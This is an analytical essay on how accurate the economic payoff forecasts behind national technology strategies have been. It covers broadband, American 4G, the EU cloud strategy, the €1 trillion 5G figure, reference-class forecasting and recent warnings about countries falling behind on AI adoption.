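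The last of these is probably the best guide, because it covers the longest period and separates building a network from using it. By its estimates, doubling the number of fixed connections raises GDP per head by about 2% immediately, with further gains later, and doubling mobile broadband raises it by about 7%. Building the networks added little on its own, beyond the ordinary boost from construction work.

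Upgrades seem to bring smaller gains than the first version of a technology did. *Economic Benefits of High-Speed Broadband Network Coverage and Service Adoption* (Briglauer, Cambini and Gugler, 2023), in its review of earlier research, reports that a 1% increase in basic broadband added 0.015–0.026% to GDP in EU countries, while the same increase in fibre added only a further 0.002–0.005%. This fits the disappointing early evidence on 5G, which also upgraded something people already had.

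Broadband did raise incomes, though nobody knows exactly by how much. But these studies measure the gain from using broadband, and a country that starts five years late gets the same gain once its people start using it. By the Ifo figures, such a country would miss out on roughly 3% of its income in each of the five years, which is a substantial but temporary loss.

### How early movers gain, and how latecomers do

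Delay causes a permanent loss only if there is a first-mover advantage. Most of the theory about such advantages comes from business schools and is about companies. Montgomery and Lieberman listed three sources of advantage in *First Movers Advantages* (1988) and later added a fourth. Their article became famous, although UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage Once Unquestioned Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* points out that it was a guide for future research and contained no new data. Applied to countries, the main mechanisms are as follows.

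A company that makes a product first gets better at making it and can use its early profits to pay for the next version. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) gives the example of Samsung, which kept its lead through several generations of memory chips by reinvesting the high profits it earned at the start of each one. But a new generation of a technology also gives latecomers a chance to enter. Samsung itself started making memory chips after American and Japanese companies and overtook them in the early 1990s.

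**Standards and network effects.** Some products become more valuable as more people use them, so an early leader tends to stay ahead. European operators agreed on a common standard for 2G mobile phones, called GSM, and Finland launched the first network in 1991. Most of the world then adopted GSM, which helped Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden become two of the largest suppliers of mobile equipment. Nokia led in phones until smartphones replaced the kind of phone it was good at making.

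Skilled people are scarce and tend to move to where the work is, which strengthens an industry's early centres. They can also leave and take their knowledge elsewhere. Britain banned its skilled textile workers from emigrating until 1824, but Samuel Slater left for the United States in 1789 and built a cotton mill there from memory.

Latecomers save money because others have already made the expensive mistakes. According to research by Edwin Mansfield, cited by Lieberman and Montgomery, imitators could copy a patented innovation for about 65% of what it had cost the original company, and had copied 60% of such innovations within four years. A latecomer also has less old equipment to protect. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), Gerschenkron argued that backward countries often industrialised differently from advanced ones and at a different speed. In one of his examples,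 Germany started making iron later than Britain but soon had better blast furnaces, because it was building new ones with the latest methods.

Acemoglu and colleagues build their model on this "advantage to being backward". A simple version, close to one that the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed in 1966, is

growth of a country's technology = φ × (frontier ÷ country's level − 1),

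where φ measures how well the country absorbs new methods. The further behind it is, the faster it improves. Suppose the frontier advances by 2% a year. A country with φ = 0.04 ends up at two-thirds of the frontier level, and one with φ = 0.08 at four-fifths, whatever level each started from. In the long run both grow by 2% a year. A late start in this model costs a country some income while it catches up, but education, management and institutions decide where it ends up. The model can't show that real latecomers will catch up, because it assumes the advantage of backwardness from the start. It does show that a permanent loss from a delay needs some further mechanism.

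The evidence on companies is mixed. In one large sample that Lieberman and Montgomery describe, pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years, but after that followers were more profitable on average. Even the early advantage may be exaggerated, because skilled companies are more likely to go first and data sets tend to leave out pioneers that failed before anyone started keeping records.

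A further problem with applying these mechanisms to countries is that nearly all of them reward companies that *sell* a technology, while most national strategies are meant to get firms and citizens to *use* it. High switching costs, for example, help the early seller but may leave the early buyer stuck with an old system while later buyers get a better one.

### Ding's argument for spreading a technology widely

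The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise economically when they spread a general-purpose technology through many industries over several decades. He thinks governments focus too much on inventing the technology first or dominating the industry that makes it, which matter much less. In his account, spreading a technology depends more on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local uses than on having a few brilliant scientists.

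Ding compares three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the most productive economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts across American manufacturing, helped by widespread training of mechanical engineers. By the 1980s Japan had taken the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, but it never overtook the United States in productivity. Ding argues this was because American firms in many industries adopted computers faster, since American universities trained far more people to write software.

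This fits much of the evidence above. Briglauer and colleagues found gains from using broadband but little from building it, and Comin and Mestieri found that the intensity of use explains the income gaps that opened in the twentieth century. It also helps explain why Japan's Fifth Generation project, which produced original research but attracted few users, did so little for the country's economy.

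Three historical cases are a small sample, and other explanations fit them too. The United States had a huge home market and cheap raw materials in the 1890s, and Japan's slow growth after 1990 owed a lot to a property crash and an ageing population. The effects of inventing a technology are also hard to separate from the effects of its spread. The United States led in making computers as well as using them, and having Intel and Microsoft at home probably helped other American firms find people who understood computers.

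A more practical objection is that governments can't always tell which technologies are general-purpose. IHS put 5G in the same class as electricity, and Ding's theory doesn't help a country that trains a generation of engineers for the wrong technology. A country can also use foreign technology very productively and still be vulnerable if the supplier cuts it off. Productivity figures don't measure that security risk.

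Ding's work also partly supports quick AI adoption, because he agrees that countries lose out when they are slow to use a technology. But he measures leads in decades, and in his cases launching something a few years earlier made very little difference.

### 4G in the United States

American officials and companies cite 4G most often as proof that countries gain from adopting a technology early. In 2011 Deloitte forecast that American operators would invest $25–53 billion in 4G between 2012 and 2016, bringing $73–151 billion of GDP growth and 371,000–771,000 jobs. In 2018 the research firm Recon Analytics estimated that 4G had added almost $100 billion to GDP in 2016 alone. It also credited America's 4G lead with bringing American companies $125 billion in revenue that might otherwise have gone to foreign ones.

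If both estimates are right, Deloitte's is the only payoff forecast in the record so far that turned out too low. But the industry had an interest in both. Deloitte sells advice to mobile operators, and CTIA, the operators' association, paid for the 2018 study while lobbying for policies to win the "race" to 5G. The later figure is also hard to interpret as a net benefit, because 3G was already spreading quickly and Americans would have bought smartphones and used apps on it, though more slowly.

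Academic research gives better support for the payoff. Briglauer and colleagues' estimates for mobile broadband, which combine 3G and 4G, are about three times as large as those for fixed broadband. 4G also reached its intended users. Phone owners noticed the difference immediately because web pages and videos that had been very slow now worked.

The claim that early 4G gave America its lead in apps is weaker. Operators in Norway and Sweden launched 4G in December 2009, before any American operator, and neither country developed a large app industry as a result. The American companies that gained most, Apple and Google, already had the iPhone and Android by 2008, so 4G sped up their growth in a market they already led. China's operators started only in December 2013, and China still produced some of the world's largest app companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Europe had much less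 4G than America in 2015, and Europeans used American apps, but they had also used American search engines and social networks before 4G. The size of the American home market and its existing software companies explain the pattern at least as well as the launch date does.

### The EU's cloud strategy

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software over the internet instead of buying machines. The European Commission's *Unleashing the Potential of Cloud Computing in Europe* (2012) said its strategy could lead to an additional €45 billion of spending on cloud services in 2020, and a cumulative €957 billion of GDP and 3.8 million jobs by that year. It also said Europe had a chance to be at the forefront of cloud computing as both a user and a supplier.

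The numbers came from the research firm IDC. *Quantitative Estimates of the Demand for Cloud Computing in Europe* (Bradshaw, Folco and colleagues, 2012) compared a scenario in which the EU did nothing new with one in which it removed the main obstacles by setting clear rules on liability, security certificates, data protection and the right to move data between suppliers.

| | No new policy | With policy | Difference | The Commission's headline |
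|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on public cloud, 2020 | €35 billion | €78 billion | €43 billion | €45 billion |
| Contribution to GDP, 2020 | €88 billion | €250 billion | €162 billion | – |
| Contribution to GDP, 2015–2020 | €357 billion | €940 billion | €583 billion | €957 billion |
| Cloud-related jobs | 1.3 million | 3.8 million | 2.5 million | 3.8 million |

The headline sentence therefore combines the €45 billion difference that policy would make with totals of €957 billion and 3.8 million jobs, which include everything IDC expected to happen anyway. IDC expected more than a third of the headline GDP gain without any strategy. The European Commission gave the smaller figures, about €600 billion and 2.5 million extra jobs, four pages later.

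Even the smaller job figure is gross, because Bradshaw and colleagues didn't subtract the jobs that firms would cut when they moved to the cloud. They thought the short-term effect on total employment would be neutral or slightly negative. Their estimate started from a model that IDC had developed for a white paper sponsored by Microsoft, which sells cloud services. The model estimated how much extra revenue firms would earn from cloud services and converted it into jobs using average revenue per employee.

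The estimated effect of policy depended heavily on a survey of 1,056 businesses. In it, 98% said they would start or increase their spending on the cloud if the obstacles went away, including 94% of those that had no plans for the cloud and weren't considering it. Bradshaw and colleagues called these answers "somewhat optimistic" and assumed that only some would turn into spending, but they still projected more than twice as much spending as in the other scenario.

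The Commission later lowered its expectations. A 2016 Deloitte study for it estimated a cumulative gain of €449 billion for 2015–2020 and about 1.6 million jobs. That is less than half of the headline figure and much closer to IDC's forecast for a future without new policy. The study was done before the period ended, and nobody seems to have measured the result after 2020, so the payoff counts as unmeasured.

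The gap arose partly because several of the policies came late. The EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, but the rules that make it easier to switch between cloud suppliers did not apply until September 2025, five years after the forecast's end date. IDC had assumed that the EU would act in the short to medium term.

Eurostat's surveys found that about 19% of EU firms with at least ten workers paid for cloud services in 2014, 36% in 2020 and 45% in 2023. Firms chose to buy these services, so they evidently find them useful. In IDC's survey, 81% of firms already using the cloud said it had lowered their IT costs, typically by 10–20%.

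The strategy failed on supply. According to Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, European providers' share of their own market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, and has stayed there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70%. European providers' sales roughly tripled over those years, but the market grew faster. First-mover advantage worked here as the theory predicts. The American companies had started earlier, learned to run enormous data centres cheaply, and sold services that customers find expensive to leave.

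A European manufacturer that rents servers from Amazon still gets the savings, so the EU could gain a good deal from using cloud computing while losing the lead in supplying it. The Commission's strategy presented the two goals together with a single GDP figure, which made it hard to see that one could succeed without the other.

### What the technologies that paid had in common

Broadband, mobile phones and cloud services were all useful to ordinary customers before most governments had a strategy for them. People already had websites to visit when broadband arrived, and firms already had software to run when they could rent a server. By contrast, the reasoning computers planned in the 1980s didn't exist yet, and the industrial uses that made up most of the 5G forecasts were still in trials. Forecasters can check in advance whether a technology is already useful by asking whether anyone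 is paying for it with their own money and for the purpose in the forecast.

The technologies that rewarded early adopters also let each user benefit without waiting for everyone else. A small firm could move its accounts to the cloud whether or not its suppliers did. The first mobile phones could call any landline, so they were useful even when few people had them. Blockchain projects such as TradeLens needed most of an industry to join before they were much use, and GOV.UK Verify needed government departments to join, but they had little reason to. Estonia's identity card had the same problem for five years, until banks and the tax office gave people reasons to use it.

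Neither condition guarantees quick results. Electricity worked well by the 1890s, and a factory could install it alone, but American factories got large gains only in the 1920s. Owners had first replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor and left everything else as it was. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Britain's Land Registry likewise gained from computers because it had redesigned the job.

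Early movers have kept their lead only when they also built up something latecomers couldn't simply buy, such as Samsung's manufacturing skill or Amazon's scale. Companies that sell a technology can gain this kind of advantage, and their home countries share in the profits. Countries that only use the technology rarely gain it, because everyone can buy the same servers, phones and routers, usually at a lower price a few years later.

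## What makes strategy forecasts go wrong?

Most of the payoff forecasts in these cases were too high, or look too high on the available evidence. Deloitte's forecast for American 4G is the main exception. This pattern suggests a bias towards optimism rather than random error, and several ordinary steps in producing and passing on a forecast can cause such a bias.

### From a study to a headline

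Companies that sell the technology pay for many of the studies. The research firm IDC, for example, based its cloud estimates for the European Commission on a model it had built for a Microsoft white paper. Qualcomm, which sells 5G chips and licenses 5G patents, commissioned the study in which IHS compared 5G to the printing press. Qualcomm's press release, *Landmark Study on Impact of 5G Mobile Technology Released* (2017), reported a result of up to $12.3 trillion of goods and services and 22 million jobs by 2035. It also said that the economist David Teece had validated IHS's work, but listed him among the people who conducted the study. Companies have little reason to publish a study that finds small benefits, though their funding doesn't make an estimate wrong and they often know their products better than officials do.

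Ministers can bias a headline forecast by choosing the largest estimate, even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose a technology will add 100 billion to output, and five consultancies each make an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 30 billion. On average, the highest of the five will be about 135 billion, so a minister who quotes it will overstate the gain by about a third. The range of estimates available for the AI strategies of 2016 to 2019 was much wider, and none of the strategies used the smallest as its headline.

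Officials also report gross benefits as if they were net. For example, the Commission's headline figure for cloud computing included growth that IDC expected without any new policy.

Forecasts based on input–output tables have a related problem, because they usually count gross jobs and don't subtract jobs lost elsewhere. The tables record what each industry buys from every other, so a forecaster can work out how much extra steel, transport and accounting follows from an extra €1 million of network equipment. The usual method assumes that the workers who supply these would otherwise be idle. The EU's 2016 study of 5G used a multiplier of this kind to get its figure of 2.3 million jobs.

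Officials sometimes quote only the top of a range, as Australian officials did with an estimate of $1,300 to $2,000. Many forecasters also allow too little time for firms to reorganise. American factories needed decades to get large gains from electricity. Hardly anyone checks the forecasts afterwards. The British government repeated its £232 billion forecast for AI a year later without trying to measure any of it. If nobody checks, economists who forecast GDP for 2030 may never learn how far off they were.

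### How €1 trillion reached the EU's auditors

One well-known figure involved most of these steps. In January 2022, the European Court of Auditors' *5G roll-out in the EU* opened by stating that 5G was expected to add up to €1 trillion to European GDP between 2021 and 2025, and could create or transform up to 20 million jobs. The auditors cited "a 2021 study" and gave its title in an endnote.

The study was Accenture's *The Impact of 5G on the European Economy* (2021). Qualcomm commissioned it, according to its contents page, and said so publicly when announcing the results along with the American study that forecast $1.5 trillion (Qualcomm, 2021). The two studies seem to share a template, since the European one's conclusion refers to a substantial impact "throughout the U.S. economy". The auditors did not mention Qualcomm, although they marked a different study as sponsored by Huawei in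 another endnote.

Accenture made its estimate in four steps:

1. It measured how industries' sales had grown in the past as more people took up 2G, 3G and 4G.
2. It applied that relationship to a forecast of 5G take-up from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body.
3. It adjusted the result for each industry, after asking advisers how much more useful 5G would be than 4G.
4. It converted the extra sales into GDP, earnings and jobs with input–output tables.

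The third step is the hardest to assess, because Accenture's description of its method doesn't give the size of the adjustments. A reader can't tell how much of the €1 trillion came from data and how much from the advisers' opinions.

Accenture's forecast of 20 million jobs from 5G assumes an unlimited supply of workers. Accenture reported that a little more than ten million people in the EU were unemployed in August 2020, about half the number of jobs it forecast. It admitted in a footnote that some of the jobs would turn into higher wages instead. The 20 million also includes part-time and temporary jobs, as well as existing jobs that 5G would "transform".

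Accenture put the infrastructure cost at €156 billion or more by 2025 but did not subtract it from the gain. Another industry study, announced in Ericsson's *5G action plan for Europe* (2020) and GSA's *5G action plan review for Europe*, did subtract costs. It estimated a net benefit to Germany of €38.5 billion from an investment of €6 billion, while Accenture's gross figure for Germany was €182 billion. The two studies may not cover the same years or uses, so the gap isn't a measure of error, but it shows how much the choice of method can matter.

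Accenture warned that firms in many industries replace their equipment only over "a decade or two", which would hold back the economic effect. Its advisers also considered how soon each industry would benefit. The firm still forecast gains of up to €1 trillion over five years.

The figure was also rounded up. Accenture's estimates add up to about €929 billion by country and €926 billion by industry. The country total includes €151 billion for Britain, which had already left the EU, so the EU's share was about €778 billion and 17 million jobs. The auditors' report correctly used the term "European GDP", but the press release, European Court of Auditors' *5G in the EU needs a booster* (2022), gave no source for the figure and changed the term to "EU GDP", which overstated the EU's gain by almost 30%.

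Journalists then changed it again. Techzine's *EU telecom watchdog warns members to accelerate 5G rollout* attributed the €1 trillion to the auditors themselves. The South China Morning Post's *5G adoption in European Union is falling behind US and China* attributed the figure to a "tech-industry study", which was more informative than the press release, but misreported 20 million jobs as 2 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *EU falls behind in global 5G race* has the same wording and the same mistake. Perhaps few people noticed the tenfold error because they could not tell which number was more plausible.

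The auditors made similar mistakes with other figures. They repeated the Commission's claim that €113 billion a year would come from four industries, when the study behind it had attributed only €62.5 billion to them. In 2021, the operators' association ETNO had already presented €113 billion, a figure from a BCG study, as an annual gain in GDP, according to IET's *Europe needs 300bn 5G investment report finds*. The €113 billion in the study behind the Commission's claim included benefits that would not appear in GDP. BCG may have reached the same figure independently, but that seems unlikely.

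Cost estimates can grow in the same way. The European Court of Auditors cited an estimate of €281–391 billion for the EU up to 2025, half for upgrading fixed lines and half for 5G. The auditors' heading rounded this to "could reach €400 billion". In the press release, the auditor responsible said that up to €400 billion would be spent on "developing 5G networks", although the 5G half was about €140–195 billion. The reason may be that people prefer large round numbers. It can't be salesmanship, because a higher cost makes 5G look less attractive.

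The five years ended in December 2025, and it is hard to find a later check by Accenture, Qualcomm or the auditors. *Europe’s €1 trillion mobile industry at a crossroads* (2026), by the trade body GSMA, puts the mobile industry's contribution to the EU economy at €1.15 trillion in 2025. But that figure covers one year and all generations of mobile technology, so it doesn't show what 5G added over the five years.

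### How accurate are technology forecasts in general?

Researchers have mostly tested whether a technology arrived on time, which is easier to check than whether it paid off. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, review the few studies that exist:

- Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be three years out. By this standard, 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.
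- Albright looked at forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, against less than half in every other field.
- Halal reported that forecasts of when a technology would reach 30% adoption, made ten years ahead, were typically between one and three years out.

These results differ partly because each researcher counted success differently. For their own test, Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, some of them from a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge them. They describe the accuracy as "quite high", but a forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically advanced country had a working system that had passed its tests, even if no army used it widely. They also left out vague predictions and removed conditions such as "if sufficient progress is made",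 which turned some estimates of what was possible into firm forecasts.

Many forecasts in national technology strategies were right that technologies such as blockchains, 5G networks and online tax returns would become available. They were wrong about how much people would use them and how much firms would gain from them.

Gartner, whose blockchain forecast Australia borrowed, also publishes the hype cycle, a chart in which expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, collapse, and then recover until the technology is in productive use. The chart is poor evidence that a disappointing technology will recover, though the technology's defenders can cite it for that purpose. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts from 2000 onwards for his essay *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that moved through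 the stages roughly as drawn, and more than 50 that appeared for a single year. Gartner chooses which technologies to show, so a missing technology hasn't necessarily failed.

There is much more data on large construction projects. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compares the actual costs and benefits of 2,062 public projects, built in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013, with the estimates made when officials decided to build. On average, roads cost 24% more than planned, railways 40% more and dams 85% more. Railways carried 34% fewer passengers than forecast, and rapid bus lines delivered 58% less benefit. The errors had not shrunk over time.

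On these figures, the average railway project delivered 66% of its forecast benefits at 140% of its forecast cost. If planners had promised £2 of benefits for every £1 spent, the public would have received about 94p for each £1 (2 × 0.66 ÷ 1.40). Flyvbjerg and Bester estimate that planners typically overstated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50–200%, depending on the type of project.

Across all the projects, though, actual benefits averaged 94% of the forecast, and the forecasts for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants were fairly accurate. One possible reason is that a new road serves people who already drive, while a new railway depends on people changing how they travel. GOV.UK Verify and industrial 5G also depended more on users changing their behaviour.

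The evidence has two weaknesses that work in opposite directions. Governments choose the projects with the best forecasts, so the sample contains too many projects whose value was overestimated by chance, even if planners are unbiased on average. But organisations with badly run projects often don't release their data, so the true overruns may be larger. The sample also contains no computer systems, and only 327 projects had data on both costs and benefits.

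### Correcting a forecast with past errors

Reference-class forecasting uses past errors to correct a new forecast. Forecasters choose a group of similar finished projects, measure how far the results missed the original estimates, and adjust the new estimate by the same proportion. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who observed that planners focus on the details of their own case and neglect how similar cases turned out.

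In *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, Flyvbjerg (2004) gave Britain's transport department a table of budget increases. For railways, he recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost for a 50% chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance. A line estimated at £1 billion would therefore need a budget of £1.4 billion or £1.57 billion, depending on how much risk of overspending ministers would accept.

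The British finance ministry applies the same principle to all kinds of projects. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) tells officials to raise their estimates of costs and time and lower their estimates of benefits, using their own organisation's past errors where they have them. Otherwise they can use the ranges in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which come from a 2002 study by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald:

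| Type of project | Added to capital cost | Added to time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% | 2–39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |
| Equipment and software development | 10–200% | 10–54% |

The upper figures are the average overruns Mott MacDonald found when it compared results with early business cases. Officials start with these figures and reduce them only when they can show they have dealt with the causes of past overruns.

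Suppose a ministry plans a software system that will cost £100 million and bring £250 million of benefits, or £2.50 for every £1. With the 200% adjustment, the expected cost is £300 million, which is more than the benefits. If managers spend £5 million dealing with half of the usual causes of overruns, the adjustment falls to 100%. The expected cost is then £205 million, and the system returns about £1.22 for every £1.

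The ministry still hasn't adjusted the benefits. If they fell short by 34%, as they did for railways, they would be worth £165 million and the system would lose money again. Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend an adjustment for benefits, so the standard tables have no figure for them, even though they are the part of a technology forecast that matters most. HM Treasury instead tells officials to work out how far benefits could fall before a project stopped being worthwhile.

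A forecaster can sometimes use a programme's own history instead. In April 2016 GOV.UK Verify had 47% of the users that its managers had forecast six months earlier. If they had applied the same ratio to their forecast of 25 million users by 2020, they would have expected about 12 million. Verify was on course for 5.4 million, so the corrected forecast would still have been more than double that, but much closer than the published one.

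The choice of reference class is open to abuse. A supporter of 5G can compare it with electricity and a critic with blockchain, and they will get opposite corrections. Reference class forecasting also needs measured results, and most payoffs in these cases are unmeasured, so nobody can yet build a table for national technology strategies like the one Flyvbjerg built for railways.

### Are ambitious figures meant to be accurate?

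Governments may publish an ambitious figure to coordinate investment. In 2016 the European Commission worried that operators wouldn't build 5G networks without customers, while industrial customers would wait for the networks. A confident figure that persuades both sides to act is useful even if it is a poor prediction. On this view, comparing the figure with GDP is the wrong way to judge it.

A fairer test would be whether the investment followed. European operators did build basic 5G, though the terms of their radio licences are a more likely cause than a GDP forecast. Standalone 5G, which many of the industrial uses needed, remains scarce. Coordination has worked better with concrete goals. From the 1990s, chipmakers published shared roadmaps of how small chip features should be by which year, so that the makers of machines and materials could prepare in time. A supplier can design a machine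 to meet a goal like that, but can't work out what to build from a forecast of €1 trillion of GDP. Inflated expectations can also be expensive for those who believe them, as Australian stockbrokers found when they prepared for a blockchain system that never arrived.

The economist Albert Hirschman offered another defence of optimism, which he called the "Hiding Hand". He argued that planners underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to solve them, so optimism gets worthwhile projects started. This sometimes happens. Flyvbjerg and Bester mention Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned and brought 90% more benefits. But they reject Hirschman's theory, because higher benefits did not make up for higher costs in 80% of projects. Their data mostly cover benefits in the first year, however, so solutions that people find later may not show up in them,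 which matters more for a new technology than for a bridge.

A forecast can also fail because governments didn't carry out the policy. The European Court of Auditors found that only 14 of the 27 member states had included the EU's 2025 goal for 5G in their national broadband plans. Many assigned radio frequencies late, and by November 2021, 23 states had not written the EU's telecoms directive into national law. The Commission had never defined how fast 5G should be. A forecaster who assumed that governments would carry out the policy can reasonably say that the forecast was never tested.

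Policy delays are common enough to include in a forecast. Suppose a gain of €100 billion depends on four policies, each with an 80% chance of arriving on time. If the chances are independent, the probability that all four arrive on time is only about 41% (0.8⁴). A forecast of €100 billion is much more useful if it also gives that probability.

The defence fits IDC's cloud forecast fairly well, because IDC also published an estimate that assumed no new policy, and the Commission's later estimate was much closer to that one. It fits Accenture's 5G forecast less well. Accenture relied on the GSMA's projections of 5G take-up. In 2021 the GSMA expected 5G to account for 35% of mobile connections in Europe by 2025, but the actual share was 43%, according to the operators' association Connect Europe. Since take-up was faster than projected, the economic gain should, by Accenture's method, have been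 at least as large as forecast.

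## What do today's warnings about falling behind on AI claim?

Since 2024, ministers, think tanks and AI companies have warned that countries slow to adopt AI will fall behind, and some add that the loss will be hard to undo. These are separate claims. A country that adopts a useful technology late misses the benefits in the meantime, as the broadband estimates showed. It stays poorer after adopting it only if early adopters gained something latecomers can't buy or copy. Few of the warnings include a figure or a date, so it is often unclear which loss the speaker means.

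### Who is warning, and in what words

In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, George Osborne (2026) wrote that a few countries would pull further ahead while others risked falling behind "in ways that will be difficult to reverse". Osborne, Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016, had joined OpenAI a month earlier, in December 2025, to lead its work with governments (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push*, 2025). His programme offers governments AI tools for schools, staff training and help with cyber security, so OpenAI gains when a government takes his advice.

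The "capability overhang" is the gap between what AI tools can do and what most people use them for. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares more than 70 countries and reports that the average user in the leading countries uses three times as much "thinking capability" as the average user in the lagging ones. OpenAI measures this by counting reasoning tokens, roughly the pieces of text a model produces while working out an answer. The comparison covers only people on ChatGPT's $20-a-month Plus plan. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages, and OpenAI concedes that people who pay that much in a poorer country may be unusually keen users.

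The threefold gap therefore measures how heavily some customers use one company's product, not how much their countries earn from it. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers, in which those who used the more advanced features reported saving more time. The survey links use to payoff, but it relies on workers' own reports, and people who are good with software may both use more features and save more time.

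In the same month, OpenAI (2026) gave the EU a milder warning that countries without broad AI uptake risk leaving economic potential "untapped". This claim is much easier to defend, because it means only that people who don't use a useful tool don't benefit from it.

*Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026), from the Tony Blair Institute, argues that countries that missed major technological revolutions ended up with persistent gaps in productivity, industry, investment and skills that "compound over time". It gives no figure for any of these gaps. It also tells governments not to oversell what AI can do in the near term. The institute was founded by Tony Blair, who set Britain's e-government targets as prime minister. It has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded Oracle, a seller of cloud computing.

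Its one detailed example is nuclear power, where public anxiety after accidents contributed to decades of stagnation. A country that builds no nuclear plants never gets their electricity, so the example is a fair warning about rejecting a technology but weaker evidence about adopting one five years after the neighbours.

In *24 Months*, Kendall wrote as Britain's technology secretary that rapid change of this kind "does not reward the countries that wait", and cited steam, electricity and silicon as precedents. Silicon is an awkward example because Samsung entered the memory chip business late and came to lead it. Kendall also wrote that the cost of using AI has been falling by a factor of ten each year. That is a reason to expect AI to spread quickly, but it also means that a country that waits a year pays far less for the same capability.

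Other governments talk about a race:

- **United States.** The AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and collect broad economic and military benefits.
- **South Korea.** President Lee Jae-myung told parliament in November 2025 that a day's delay in the age of AI means falling a generation behind. Nobody could take that literally as a forecast.
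- **European Union.** Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in February 2025 that the AI race was far from over, which implies that Europe can still catch up.
- **India.** Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a $200 billion boost from the February summit. These were investment pledges, not a payoff.

Some of the same people also stress how well a country deploys a technology, which weakens the case for hurry because a country can start early and still deploy it badly. Google's *AI Pioneers* (2025) urges governments to act now, but it also argues from history that the countries that gain most are those that deploy a technology best, not necessarily those that invent it. In Delhi, the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, who has taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic, likewise praised India for seeing that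 leadership depends on deployment, according to News On AIR's *Former UK PM Rishi Sunak Says India Poised to Lead in AI* (2026). Ding makes a similar argument about general-purpose technologies.

### Europe and the internet

The best evidence for a lasting gap is Europe's experience with computers and the internet. Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU* (2024) shows that output per hour in 11 euro-area countries had reached 95% of the American level by 1995. Productivity then grew by 2.3% a year in the United States and 1.1% in those countries until 2010, which left Europe about 20% behind, where it has stayed. If Europe had simply adopted the internet five years late, it should have caught up by now.

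This supports the Tony Blair Institute's use of "persistent" but not of "compound". Since 2010, productivity has grown at about the same rate on both sides of the Atlantic, so the gap has neither closed nor widened. In Comin and Hobijn's model of adoption lags, too, a country that always adopts late stays poorer by a constant percentage.

Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank who reported on EU competitiveness in 2024, attributes the persistence of the gap between Europe and America largely to the technology sector. America had the companies that made and sold digital products, and those companies kept their lead, as Amazon and Microsoft did in cloud computing. But Draghi also blames the slow spread of digital tools among other European firms, which gives some support to the warnings about adoption. It is hard to establish how much of the gap came from selling digital products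 and how much from using them, so it is unclear whether faster adoption of AI could prevent a repeat.

### The claim of 8% or 2%

The most specific warning comes from Implement Consulting Group, in work commissioned by Google. The group estimates that generative AI could add 8% to the EU's GDP in ten years, or €1.2–1.4 trillion a year, if firms adopt it widely. If adoption comes five years late, the gain in the tenth year would be only 2%.

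The consultants followed a method that the investment bank Goldman Sachs had published in 2023:

1. They took 39 kinds of work activity from O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves, and estimated how much of each activity generative AI could do. They assumed it could do nothing above level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty.
2. They applied these estimates to about 900 occupations and converted the results to European jobs. AI would assist the worker in 61% of jobs, take over much of the work in 7%, and leave 32% alone.
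3. They assumed that assisted workers would produce more, and that displaced workers would move to slightly less productive jobs. Assisted workers account for €1.0–1.1 trillion of the gain.
4. They spread the gain over time along an S-curve, like the one PwC used in 2017. Half of all adoption comes after about ten years and the rest over another 10 to 15.

Some of these assumptions now look cautious. The cut-off at level 4 dates from 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. According to OpenAI's report, the best models could reliably complete tasks about one minute long in 2022 and more than 30 minutes long by January 2026.

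Other assumptions make the gain look larger than it would be. The 8% is a gross figure, and the consultants warn that it may not all be extra growth, since GDP forecasts already include some growth from new technology. A later version, Implement Consulting Group's *AI as driver of competitiveness in D9+* (2025), written for ministers from a group of digitally advanced EU countries, adds that the stock of capital has to grow in step with productivity. If a country's buildings, machines and software are worth three times its yearly GDP, 8% more of them would cost about a quarter of a year's GDP.

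### How the figures travelled

Google had used a similar figure before this study came out. In *Now is the AI opportunity for Europe*, Brittin (2023), writing as Google's president for the region, cited a report by the consultancy Public First that put the gain for the EU at €1.2 trillion. When this study came out, Brittin (2024) used it in *AI can boost growth and make Europe more competitive* to call for urgent action. The two consultancies' estimates are similar, but Google paid for both.

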